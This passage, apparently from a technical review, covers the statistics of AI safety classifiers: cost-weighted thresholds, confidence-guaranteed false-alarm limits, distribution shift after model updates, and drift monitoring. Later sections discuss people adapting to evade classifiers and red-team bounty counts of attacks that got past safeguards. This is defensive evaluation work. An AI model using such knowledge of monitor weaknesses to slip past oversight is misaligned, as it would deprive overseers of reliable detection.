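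Millard and colleagues suggest adding the best net benefit that recalibration could achieve. The cost curve built from the lowest lines doesn't need this correction because it depends only on the ROC curve.

Confidence bands can make these displays hard to read. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* recommends choosing a few key thresholds and reporting an interval for the difference in net benefit at each. These intervals account for the correlation between the curves, which separate bands do not, but they don't help a reader whose costs imply a threshold between the chosen ones.

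### Disputed costs

Few people could say whether missing a dangerous answer is 500 or 5,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) call the choice of costs subjective and lacking in consensus, which is why analysts draw the whole ROC curve. An operator can also avoid stating costs by fixing a maximum false-alarm rate, but that limit still implies a judgement about them. On the normal-score curve, a limit of 0.1% is the best choice only if a miss is about 190 times as bad as a false alarm.

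The operator often needs only a rough range of costs and prevalences. Provost and Fawcett convert such a range into a range of slopes, which identifies a section of the hull. Suppose the people involved agree only that a miss is as bad as 300 to 3,000 false alarms. The threshold with 0.3% false alarms is then always close to the best of the four. Per million outputs, its total cost exceeds that of the best choice by the equivalent of 500 false alarms at the low end of the range and 2,000 at the high end. The excess could reach 15,000 for the 0.1% threshold and 6,600 for the 1% threshold.

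*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging the cost over such a range. This answers a 2017 criticism by Assel and colleagues that the Brier score averages over every possible cost ratio, including ones no clinician would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues also object to accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad but was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of the three 2024 conferences they surveyed. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests how the cost ratio affects results for a system in which language models moderate content and pass some cases to people. It recalculates expected cost with a human review costing 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9 times as much as a mistake, and finds that the ranking of the models changes with the ratio.

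Screening is less accurate overall when each team sets its threshold by its own costs. Feng and colleagues show that if decision makers use different thresholds on the same ROC curve, their pooled detection and false-alarm rates give a point below the curve. If one team screens half the traffic at the 0.1% threshold and another screens the rest at the 1% threshold, together they have 0.55% false alarms and 94% detection. Using the 0.3% threshold everywhere would catch more harm with fewer false alarms. Different thresholds make sense if the traffic or the consequences differ, but not if the teams merely disagree about how bad the same errors are.

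The formula also assumes that costs add up one output at a time. Flores and colleagues distinguish this case from one with a fixed quota of positive decisions. A review team that can read 1,000 flags a day is closer to the quota case. The 1,001st flag may displace a more important one, so the cost of a false alarm depends on the length of the queue.

### Harms of unequal severity

An average cost per miss can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a million outputs include 100 harmful ones, of which 99 cost 100 units each if missed and one costs 90,100. The average is 1,000. A classifier that misses 5% of both kinds has an expected cost from misses of 5,000 per million outputs. A second classifier misses half of the severe kind and about 4.5% of the mild kind, so it also detects 95% of harmful outputs, but its expected cost from misses is about 45,500. The two classifiers can have the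 same operating point even though the second's misses cost about nine times as much.

The evaluator can replace the detection rate with the share of total harm that the classifier prevents, weighting each harmful output by how much harm it does. If the classifier scores each category separately, each category can also have its own threshold. Both remedies require enough examples of severe harm. The invented test set would contain only two, and even if the classifier caught both, the exact 95% upper limit on its miss rate for severe harm would be 78%. An evaluator who cares most about severe harm therefore has to collect those examples deliberately.

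### False alarms that fall on scientists

Some users also get more false alarms than others. DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.7% of short harmless security requests. If a security researcher sends 50 such requests a day, the probe would flag three or four on average. A biologist whose ordinary questions resemble requests for help with a weapon could face the same problem with a classifier for biological misuse.

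Harmless security requests barely affect the overall false-alarm rate. If they make up one prompt in 1,000, they account for only about 1% of false alarms. An operator could therefore reduce the total cost while making the system much worse for people who do security work.

One option is to give this group's false alarms their own term in the expected cost, as DeepMind did in its test score. Here too, the weight on a rate can mislead. DeepMind gave the false-alarm rate a weight of 2 for hard negatives and 50 for ordinary traffic. If hard negatives make up 1 prompt in 1,000, these weights imply that flagging one is about 40 times as serious as flagging an ordinary prompt. Flagging a hard negative counts as the less serious error only if hard negatives make up more than about 4% of traffic.

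The operator could also use a different threshold for verified researchers. If misuse is a tenth as common among them, the ROC curve's slope at the best threshold rises from 10 to 100, which favours a higher threshold. But the operator would need a separate ROC curve for this group, because its harmless requests score higher than other people's. DeepMind's percentages for harmless security conversations are consistent with 7 false alarms among 61 examples. The exact 95% interval for that false alarm rate is about 5% to 22%.

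## How can a threshold be set so that a false-alarm limit holds with known confidence?

An operator who cannot settle the costs may instead set a maximum false-alarm rate, say 0.1% of harmless outputs. Choosing the threshold where the measured rate equals 0.1% does not reliably keep the true rate within that limit, because the highest harmless scores vary by chance from one test set to another. If they happen to be lower than usual, the threshold will be too low and the true rate will exceed 0.1%. In the running example, the threshold would be the 21st highest harmless score, which flags 20 of the 20,000 harmless test outputs. With a threshold chosen this way, the true rate exceeds 0.1% in 56% of test sets.

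Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with both classes equally common, and set a threshold on each for a 5% false-alarm limit. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Averaging the measured rate over five parts of the data, as in cross-validation, did not help. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports that false-alarm rates also varied for a detector of hidden marks in AI output. Over 20 random splits of the data, thresholds set for 5% false alarms gave measured rates of 2.4% to 8.6% on held-out cases, though some of that spread comes from the limited size of the held-out sets.

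*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the relative error depends on how many false alarms the evaluator expects to see. Setting the threshold with the same relative precision therefore takes 50 times as many harmless outputs at a limit of 0.1% as at 5%.

Some methods guarantee the limit only on average. The standard conformal method ranks each new output among the 20,000 harmless test outputs, counting the new output itself, and flags it if it falls in the top 0.1%. The resulting threshold flags 19 of the test outputs. Its true false-alarm rate averages just under 0.1% over many test sets, but exceeds 0.1% for 47% of them. Simić (2020), in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, uses a version that doesn't count the new output, so its average is slightly too high, at 0.105%. Simić also notes that the guarantee would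 require a fresh calibration sample for every output. An operator has only one test set and needs a threshold whose false-alarm rate is probably within the limit when set from that one.

### The umbrella algorithm

Neyman–Pearson classification minimises one error rate while keeping the other below a limit α, except with a small probability δ. Tong and colleagues call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. With false alarms as the error to limit, it has four steps:

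1. Split the harmless examples at random into two halves. Train the classifier on one half and the harmful examples, and set the other half, n outputs, aside.
2. Score the n held-out outputs and sort the scores from lowest to highest, T₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ T₍ₙ₎.
3. For each rank k, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from n.
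4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and flag every output that scores above T₍ₖ₎.

An operator who already has a classifier can skip the training and use all the harmless test outputs in step 2, as long as the developer did not train the classifier on any of them.

For the proof, let c be the score that a share α of all harmless outputs exceeds. The threshold T₍ₖ₎ produces too many false alarms only if it lies below c, and then at least k of the n held-out scores lie below c. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the probability of failure is the binomial sum v(k). This holds for any shape of score distribution, and ties can only make failure less likely. Searching over the ranks does not weaken the guarantee, because the chosen rank depends on n, α and δ but not on the scores.

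The threshold T₍ₖ₎ flags n − k of the held-out harmless outputs, and v(k) is the chance of at most n − k false alarms when the true rate is exactly α. With α = 0.1% and n = 20,000, the expected number of false alarms is 20. The chance of 12 or fewer is 3.9%, and the chance of 13 or fewer is 6.6%. For 95% confidence, the threshold can therefore flag at most 12 of these outputs, so the operator sets it at the 13th highest harmless score.

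There is also a minimum sample size. By the same calculation as for the rule of three, even the highest held-out score is a safe enough threshold only if

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To meet a false-alarm limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 2,995 harmless outputs. The table shows the benefit of larger samples, with detection rates calculated from the normal-score curve.

| Harmless outputs | Most that may be flagged | Measured false-alarm rate | Average true rate | Detection rate at that true rate |
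|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% | 0.033% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.040% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 0.050% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 0.06% | 0.065% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% | 0.084% | 89% |

With 20,000 harmless outputs, the guarantee costs about two points of detection.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the DKW inequality to set a threshold for a detector of unsafe content. With the operator's 20,000 harmless outputs, that inequality cannot certify a 0.1% false-alarm limit, because its allowance for sampling error is 0.96 percentage points, almost ten times the limit. The operator would need about 1.8 million harmless outputs. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compares exact binomial limits with Hoeffding's inequality, whose allowance has the same form as DKW's. When there are no errors, the exact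 method needs only about 2α times as many examples as Hoeffding's inequality to certify a limit of α, or one five-hundredth as many at 0.1%.

Mislabelled examples can make the umbrella algorithm far too strict. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes this problem and describes an adjusted version. If 20 of the 20,000 outputs labelled harmless are actually harmful, most of them use up the allowance of 12 false alarms, and the threshold has to rise until the detection rate on the normal-score curve is only about 58%. Labelling the classifier's false alarms as harmful is more dangerous, because the true false-alarm rate can then exceed the limit with probability far above δ. Tong and colleagues also assume that outputs are independent, so including many variants of one prompt would weaken the guarantee.

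### Neyman–Pearson ROC bands

The operator must choose the false-alarm limit before running the algorithm. To help with that choice, Tong and colleagues propose a plot called an NP-ROC band. Its horizontal axis shows an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For each possible threshold T₍ₖ₎, this limit is the smallest α that makes v(k) at most δ. The vertical axis shows limits on the detection rate at that threshold.

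In the invented test set with δ = 5%, the threshold that flags 20 harmless outputs appears at 0.145% on this axis, not at its observed rate of 0.1%, and the threshold that flags 12 appears at 0.097%. If the second threshold also catches 174 of the 200 harmful outputs, the plot shows the limits on its detection rate as a vertical line from about 82% to 91%. Drawing such a line for every threshold and joining the ends with steps gives the band.

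Someone who trains a classifier and draws the band from the same data must split both classes. Half the harmless and half the harmful examples go into training. The remaining harmless examples are used to set the thresholds, and the remaining harmful ones to bound the detection rate. The umbrella algorithm holds back no harmful examples because it does not guarantee a detection rate.

At each horizontal position, the detection rate lies between the two ends of the line with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This guarantee applies to each limit separately, with no correction for the number of limits, so an NP-ROC band is a set of joined pointwise intervals, not a simultaneous band. Tong and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for choosing the limit from the data, which a pointwise guarantee does not cover. In one of their simulations, they use the band to conclude that a user who wants to miss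 at most half the cases should accept a limit above 20%. To use the band this way safely, an operator could choose a limit from it and then run the umbrella algorithm on fresh harmless outputs.

### Choosing the limit after seeing the data

In *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) measured how often an error limit fails when the threshold is chosen after seeing the data. They used a neural network that identifies which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. In each of 20,000 runs, they picked the threshold with the lowest sum of measured miss and false-alarm rates, then computed an upper limit on the miss rate as if they had fixed the threshold beforehand. The true miss rate should have exceeded this limit in at most 10% of runs, but with 300 or 500 calibration images it did so in 14%.

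Nguyen and colleagues offer three versions of an upper limit on the true rate that, like a simultaneous band, holds at all thresholds at once. One extends the DKW inequality to errors that are fractions, such as the share of a photograph's objects that the network misses, and adds √(ln(e/δ)/2n) to the measured rate. It holds for any sample size but was very conservative in their experiments. Another uses the bootstrap to estimate the largest gap between the true and measured rates, and is valid only for large samples.

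The third version, restricted risk resampling, covers only thresholds whose measured error rate is below a chosen level r. Because this set of thresholds depends on the data, the method first bootstraps the whole range to estimate how far off the measured rates might be. It then widens the restricted range by twice that amount and bootstraps again. With 500 images, the limits were only about one percentage point looser on average than the invalid ones.

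An allowance of one percentage point is small compared with a miss rate of several percent, but not compared with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. With 20,000 harmless outputs and r = 0.2%, the widened range would reach about 2.5%. Even if we accept a 10% chance of failure, the allowance over that range would be about 0.19 percentage points. This is larger than the limit itself, so the method could not certify 0.1%.

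An earlier method by Bates and colleagues does much better here because its allowance shrinks at low rates. It uses the generalised Simes inequality, which gives a limit for each of the n ordered scores such that all the limits hold together. At the edge of the curve, if i harmless outputs score above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate is at most about

{2 ln(1/δ) + 1.39i} / n.

With 20,000 outputs and 95% confidence, this bound is just under 0.1% when i is 10. An operator who chooses the limit after seeing the data can therefore flag 10 harmless test outputs instead of 12. The bound is loose at higher rates. With 2,000 flagged, it is 13.9%, compared with 10.9% for a one-sided DKW bound. Bates and colleagues therefore combine it with a large-sample bound that is tighter at those rates, and use simulation to make the combination valid for any sample size.

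Another option is to list the candidate rules in advance and apply a Bonferroni correction. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for 315 combinations of method, threshold and budget in image classification, giving each exact binomial bound an error probability of 0.05/315. When the operator fixes the limit beforehand, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids the correction by testing thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, and stopping at the first failure.

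The table shows how many harmless outputs out of 20,000 each rule would let the operator flag under a 0.1% limit. The variance-based formula in the table comes from *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026).

| Rule | What holds | Most that may be flagged | Detection rate on the normal-score curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate equals the limit | Nothing | 20 | 90% |
| Standard conformal threshold | The limit, on average over test sets | 19 | 90% |
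| Umbrella algorithm | One limit, with 95% confidence | 12 | 88% |
| Exact limits with Bonferroni correction | Four preset thresholds | 10 | 87% |
| Simes bound | Every threshold | 10 | 87% |
| Exact limits with Bonferroni correction | 315 preset rules | 5 | 83% |
| Variance-based formula | One limit, with 95% confidence | 4 | 81% |
| DKW inequality | Every threshold | Cannot certify | – |

The choice of bound matters more than whether it covers one threshold or all of them. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* gives a formula that shows how conservative DKW is. If DKW limits have a 10% chance of failing somewhere on the curve, the chance of failure at a limit of 5% is less than one in a million. *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2023) proves a version whose allowance shrinks with the square root of the false-alarm rate, but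 it does not give the constants an operator would need to compute a threshold.

More recent work bounds the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, rank each new case among the harmless calibration cases. The ranks of new harmless cases have a joint distribution that depends only on the number of calibration cases and new ones. Song and colleagues simulate this distribution to bound the number of false alarms at every threshold, and they can make the bound tightest in the region that matters. Dividing that bound by the number of flags gives a limit on the false share without an estimate of prevalence. On simulated and real data, their bounds were valid and much tighter than earlier ones based on DKW.

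This approach still fails in the running example because harm is rare. The usual threshold flags about 1,090 of a million live outputs. Even the exact limit on the false-alarm rate at that one threshold, 0.145%, allows about 1,450 false alarms, so the operator could not rule out that every flag is false. The operator would need far more harmless calibration outputs to get a useful bound.

### Guaranteeing a detection rate

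An operator who cares more about missed harm than false alarms can swap the two classes in the umbrella algorithm, then sort the held-out harmful scores and work out how many may fall below the threshold. Suppose the operator has 200 such scores and wants 95% confidence that the classifier catches at least 90% of harmful outputs. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of 12 or fewer misses among the 200 would be 3.2%, and the chance of 13 or fewer would be 5.7%, which exceeds the 5% allowed. The classifier may therefore miss at most 12, a measured detection rate of 94%. The threshold is the 13th lowest harmful score, and the classifier flags everything at or above it.

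The harmful outputs now limit what the operator can promise.

| Guaranteed detection rate | Fewest harmful outputs needed | Misses allowed among 200 | False-alarm rate on the normal-score curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 12 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 59 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 98% | 149 | 0 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 299 | Cannot certify | – |

Adding harmless outputs would not change these guarantees, but it would let the operator estimate the false-alarm rate more precisely. Adding harmful outputs would allow a threshold with far fewer false alarms. With 2,000 harmful outputs, the operator could choose a threshold that misses 177 of them and still guarantee 90% detection, and the false-alarm rate would drop to about 0.12%.

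A strict guarantee also depends heavily on the lowest few scores among the harmful outputs. To guarantee 98% detection from a sample of 200 harmful outputs, the operator has to set the threshold at the lowest score in the sample. If the classifier scores one of those outputs like a typical harmless one, that threshold would flag about half of all traffic.

Tong and colleagues give a real example in which the rarer class matters more. They predicted state-led mass killings from 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a killing. Holding out half of those 60 gives 30 cases, which can certify a miss rate no lower than 7.4% with 90% confidence. They concluded from their band that false alarms would be at most 40% if they accepted a 20% limit on misses.

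No single threshold guarantees both 0.1% false alarms and 90% detection for the invented classifier. The false-alarm limit requires a threshold that catches about 88% of harmful outputs, and the detection guarantee requires a lower one. An operator could use both thresholds, blocking outputs above the higher one, passing those below the lower one, and sending the rest to reviewers. On the normal-score curve, reviewers would receive about 1,500 outputs per million. If each threshold has 95% confidence, both guarantees hold together with at least 90% confidence. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends this idea by limiting both error rates among the cases that the classifier decides. Its joint guarantee covers all pairs of thresholds, so the method can search for the best pair. If the calibration data lack one class, the method leaves every case undecided.

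A guarantee about harm can also be weaker than it sounds. *CORA* (2026), a method for screening the actions of AI agents that operate phones, limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and allowed, for example to 1%. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, an operator could meet that limit by letting everything through. To require the equivalent of 90% detection, the operator would have to set the limit at 0.001% of all outputs. The formula in *CORA* adds one to the number of harmful cases let through in calibration, then divides by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration cases. Even if the classifier missed nothing, the operator would therefore need at least 99,999 labelled outputs from traffic, of which only about ten would be harmful.

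## When does a band stop describing the classifier in use?

Every band in the preceding sections assumes that future outputs in each class, harmless or harmful, come from the same distribution as the test outputs in that class. It also assumes that the classifier still scores outputs as it did during the test. A larger test set narrows the band but does not make these assumptions true.

### Harmless traffic that differs from the test set

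A false-alarm rate is an average over many kinds of harmless output, and the rate can differ greatly between kinds. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of Anthropic's classifiers on two public sets of harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the questions in one set and 26.05% in the other, which is harder and more technical. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

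A small change in the mix of traffic can matter at low false-alarm rates. If the invented classifier flagged a quarter of some kind of hard question, and such questions grew from almost nothing to 0.4% of harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate would double from 0.1% to 0.2%. That is above 0.15%, the upper end of the exact interval from the test set.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, set a threshold on one kind of harmless prompt and applied it to another. The first kind was 236 ordinary instructions with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal. For each of 15 language models, the team set a linear probe's threshold so that it flagged as many of these prompts as the model refused. The second kind was harmless requests written in the style of attempts to get past safeguards. At the same threshold,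 the probe flagged a median of 59% of these requests across the models. The models refused only 4% of them.

The threshold was imprecise because it depended on only a few flagged prompts, but sampling error cannot explain a rate of 59%. If the probe flagged 12 of the 236 prompts, for example, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the rate for that kind of prompt would be about 9%.

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) makes sampling error and shift easier to tell apart. The team used seven models that judge images and text, and chose thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on the training part of one benchmark. On the test part of the same benchmark, the average false-alarm rate was 5.9% when the team also chose the wording of the models' instructions to suit the 5% target. For a single model, a gap of 0.9 points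 is within sampling error, since the test part held only about 1,260 safe inputs. On a second benchmark, the same thresholds and wordings gave an average of 16.2%. A method such as the umbrella algorithm could have dealt with the first gap but not the second.

Some of the second gap may come from a difference in what "unsafe" means, because labels in the second benchmark apply to an image and a question together, while those in the first apply to the image alone. Converting the scores into better probabilities did not help. Two such conversions, fitted on the first benchmark, gave false-alarm rates of 17.4% and 19.5% on the second.

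A threshold can also produce fewer refusals than intended. In three systems that Cunningham and colleagues tuned to 0.1% on WildChat, the refusal rate on live traffic was between 0.036% and 0.073%.

### A new model under an old threshold

A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so updating that model changes the probe's scores even if the probe stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and then replaced the monitored model with an updated version. They ran 18 such tests on 16 public updates.

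Most of the first nine tests replaced a base model with its chat-tuned version, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. Most of the other nine updated a model that was already chat-tuned, and the rate at least doubled in two of those nine and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test with the large fall, the false-alarm rate dropped to about a twentieth of its previous value, and detection dropped from 74% to 37%. The area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.006.

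The area under the ROC curve can stay the same after an update because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding half a standard deviation to every score from the invented classifier, for example, leaves its normal-score ROC curve unchanged. But the old threshold now gives 0.48% false alarms and 96% detection instead of 0.1% and 90%. The band still contains the true curve, but the operating point has moved along it, so an operator who checks only the curve after an update would miss the change.

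Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts from the original test, scores them again with the updated model, and estimates the ratio of the new false-alarm rate to the old one as

{1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)} / {1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)},

where T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the new ones. The first group of updates, tested at many layers of the models, gave 156 cases. The check raised a warning in 92% of those where the rate had doubled or halved, and stayed silent in 90% of the others. A rule that used the area under the curve caught 2%. The formula assumes normal tails, which is a stronger assumption at 0.1% than at 1%, so an operator with 20,000 stored prompts could simply count how many now score above the threshold.

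Choosing a new threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first group of tests. At a 0.1% limit, 1,000 prompts would produce about one false alarm, so the operator would need many more stored prompts. The operator could run the umbrella algorithm on the new scores. If the classifier screens outputs, the operator also has to generate new answers instead of rescoring the old ones, because the updated model writes different answers.

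### People who adapt to the classifier

Some of the people behind harmful traffic want to get past the classifier, and those who notice what it blocks will move towards the kinds of harmful output it misses. This shift lowers the overall detection rate, which depends on the mix of harmful outputs. Such evasion hardly affects harmless traffic.

Suppose 2 of the 200 harmful test outputs belong to a kind that the classifier never detects. They lower the measured detection rate by about one point. If that kind grows to half of all harmful traffic, detection falls from 90% to about 45%, and if it makes up all of it, to zero. The original band may still be correct for the original mix. A kind of harm missing from the test set does not affect the band at all.

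A band that accounts only for sampling error cannot bound the miss rate that determined people can reach. A 95% band's probability assumes that harmful outputs are drawn at random, without regard to the classifier, and someone who searches for a miss is not drawing at random. Persistence helps even someone who learns nothing from failed attempts. If the classifier caught each of ten attempts independently with probability 90%, at least one would get through 65% of the time.

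### What the red-team counts measure

Evaluators can pay people to search for failures and count what they find, as Cunningham and colleagues did for four systems. They counted a serious failure when one attack drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The intervals below treat each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare events that occur independently at a constant rate.

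| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

All four intervals include every rate from 1.00 to 2.05. This overlap alone is weak evidence, but a direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. If the first and last systems had the same underlying rate, the first would account for at least 13 of their 14 failures about 15% of the time. The counts suggest improvement but don't establish it. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because one person's queries and discoveries are related.

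The ratio of 13 to 695,000, or 0.002%, is not a miss rate. The denominator includes every query from participants whose refusal rate exceeded 5%, whether or not an unguarded model would have given a harmful answer. The numerator counts attacks, not outputs. One attack can produce many harmful answers that the classifier misses, and an attack that works on only five questions isn't counted. Someone who finds a working attack can reuse it, so the classifier may fail on a far higher share of their later queries than of the queries they made while searching.

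The searches differed too. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes could have made failures easier to find, in which case the counts would understate how much the newer systems improved. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The result also depends on who is searching. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks on the two-stage system that worked more broadly than any found in the programme. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in their earlier exercise also represented only a subset of potential adversaries.

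### Separate curves and worst-case envelopes

The simplest way to handle a changing mix of traffic is to estimate a separate ROC curve for each kind. The operator can then recompute the overall error rates for any mix and see which kind has the worst ones. Error rates can vary widely between kinds. DeepMind's miss rates, for example, ranged from 2.4% to 42.5% across different sets of attacks. This approach assumes that the evaluator has listed the kinds that matter and that outputs within each kind stay the same.

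Dividing the test set by kind of output also leaves less data for each kind. If the invented test set divided evenly into ten kinds, each would have 2,000 harmless outputs and 20 harmful ones. Zero false alarms among the 2,000 would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 0.15%, and catching all 20 harmful outputs with a true miss rate of 14%.

An evaluator can build a worst-case envelope without a list by limiting how far each distribution can move. The limit is usually on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if this distance is at most ρ, a conformal guarantee of 1 − α weakens to 1 − α − ρ.

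The same idea extends a band for the ROC curve. Let ρ_neg and ρ_pos be the limits for harmless and harmful outputs. At the threshold where the new false-alarm rate is t, the old rate was between t − ρ_neg and t + ρ_neg, and the detection rate has changed by at most ρ_pos. If L and U are the band's limits, the new curve R* therefore satisfies

L(t − ρ_neg) − ρ_pos ≤ R*(t) ≤ U(t + ρ_neg) + ρ_pos.

Setting ρ_pos to 10% reduces the lower limit on the detection rate by ten percentage points. Setting ρ_neg to just 0.1% removes that lower limit entirely at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because every false alarm that the test predicted could now come from the part of traffic that changed. With ρ_neg at 0.05% and ρ_pos at 10%, the invented classifier's detection rate at 0.1% false alarms could be as low as 76%, before any allowance for sampling error.

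*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) also allows every score to move by a small distance ε. This suits model updates better, since they can shift all the scores a little. With or without this allowance, someone has to choose the limits, and the test set can't show how far future traffic will move. When people adapt to the classifier, the only safe choice of ρ_pos is close to 1, and the envelope then gives no information about detection.

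### Reweighting the test set

An evaluator who has unlabelled outputs from new traffic can reweight the old test set to resemble them. Each labelled output is weighted by how common such outputs are in the new traffic divided by how common they are in the test set. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) states the main assumption, called covariate shift, which is that the features of the cases may change in frequency, but cases with the same features must be as likely to be positive as before. The model used to estimate the weights must also be correct.

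The effect of a change in prevalence depends on what is assumed to stay constant. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) gives formulas for three assumptions. Suppose prevalence doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000. If the two error rates stay the same, the invented classifier's precision rises from 8% to 15%. If precision stays at 8% and the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful also stays the same, the false-alarm rate roughly doubles. The third assumption, that several odds change by the same factor, gives a precision of about 11%. Only the first assumption keeps the operating point measured in the test. Choosing among the three requires knowing why harm became more common.

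Weights can fail without any visible sign. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) estimated them by training a model to tell old inputs from new ones using the classifiers' internal representations. For three of four safety classifiers, the model separated old from new perfectly and every old input received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no useful effect. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped on the one shift that Leong retested. But the old inputs in this experiment were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the experiment also violated the covariate-shift assumption.

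Even correct weights reduce the information at the left edge. If one of the 20 false alarms in the invented test set has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1, the 20 together provide less information than four equally weighted ones. An evaluator also cannot weight a kind of output that the test set lacks.

### Re-estimating on a schedule

Collecting fresh data avoids most of these assumptions. An operator can draw new harmless outputs from live traffic every month and after each model update, and use them to choose a new threshold. This assumes only that traffic stays stable until the next draw. New harmful outputs are harder to get, and last month's examples may be out of date if people have adapted.

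Each new threshold adds another chance of error. To be 95% confident that all twelve thresholds in a year stay within a 0.1% false-alarm limit, the operator needs a Bonferroni correction. Each threshold could then flag at most 8 of a month's 20,000 harmless outputs, compared with 12 for a single threshold.

### Watching the flag rate

Between these dates, the operator can monitor the share of traffic the classifier flags, which requires no labels. In the running example, this share should be about 0.109%. Checking an ordinary 95% interval every day would eventually produce a false warning, so continuous monitoring needs a test that stays valid however often the operator checks.

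Leong describes one that works like a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each output, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(x − μ₀),

where x is 1 if the classifier flags the output and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the expected flag rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which the operator must choose before seeing x. With λ = 1, each flag almost doubles the stake and each unflagged output reduces it by 0.109%. As long as the flag rate is still μ₀, these gains and losses balance on average, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 5%. The operator treats a stake of 20 as a warning.

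If the flag rate doubles just as monitoring starts, this bet takes about 7,000 outputs to give a warning. Detecting a 10% rise takes about 570,000 outputs, even with a bet sized for that rise. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the delay grows as the harmful change gets smaller.

A long quiet period lengthens the delay because the stake shrinks during it. After a million normal outputs, the bet with λ = 1 would need about 800,000 more to detect a doubling. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a monitor for safety classifiers, avoids this by measuring each counter from its lowest point so far. It sets its warning thresholds by replaying drift-free traffic, so its protection against false warnings depends on that traffic being typical.

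Leong also tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. In 86.8% of 800 simulated streams, it detected an abrupt switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones and raised no false warning on a matching stream that did not change. But at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a window of 100 outputs would contain no harm 99% of the time. Typical traffic is also hard to define, and on more varied traffic the monitor's false warnings became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated it.

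The flag rate also changes little when the classifier misses more harmful outputs. If the invented classifier's detection rate fell from 90% to 45%, flags per million outputs would fall from about 1,090 to 1,045, and that number varies by about 33 in either direction by chance alone. A burst of attempts to get past the classifier might raise the flag rate, but only through the attempts that fail.

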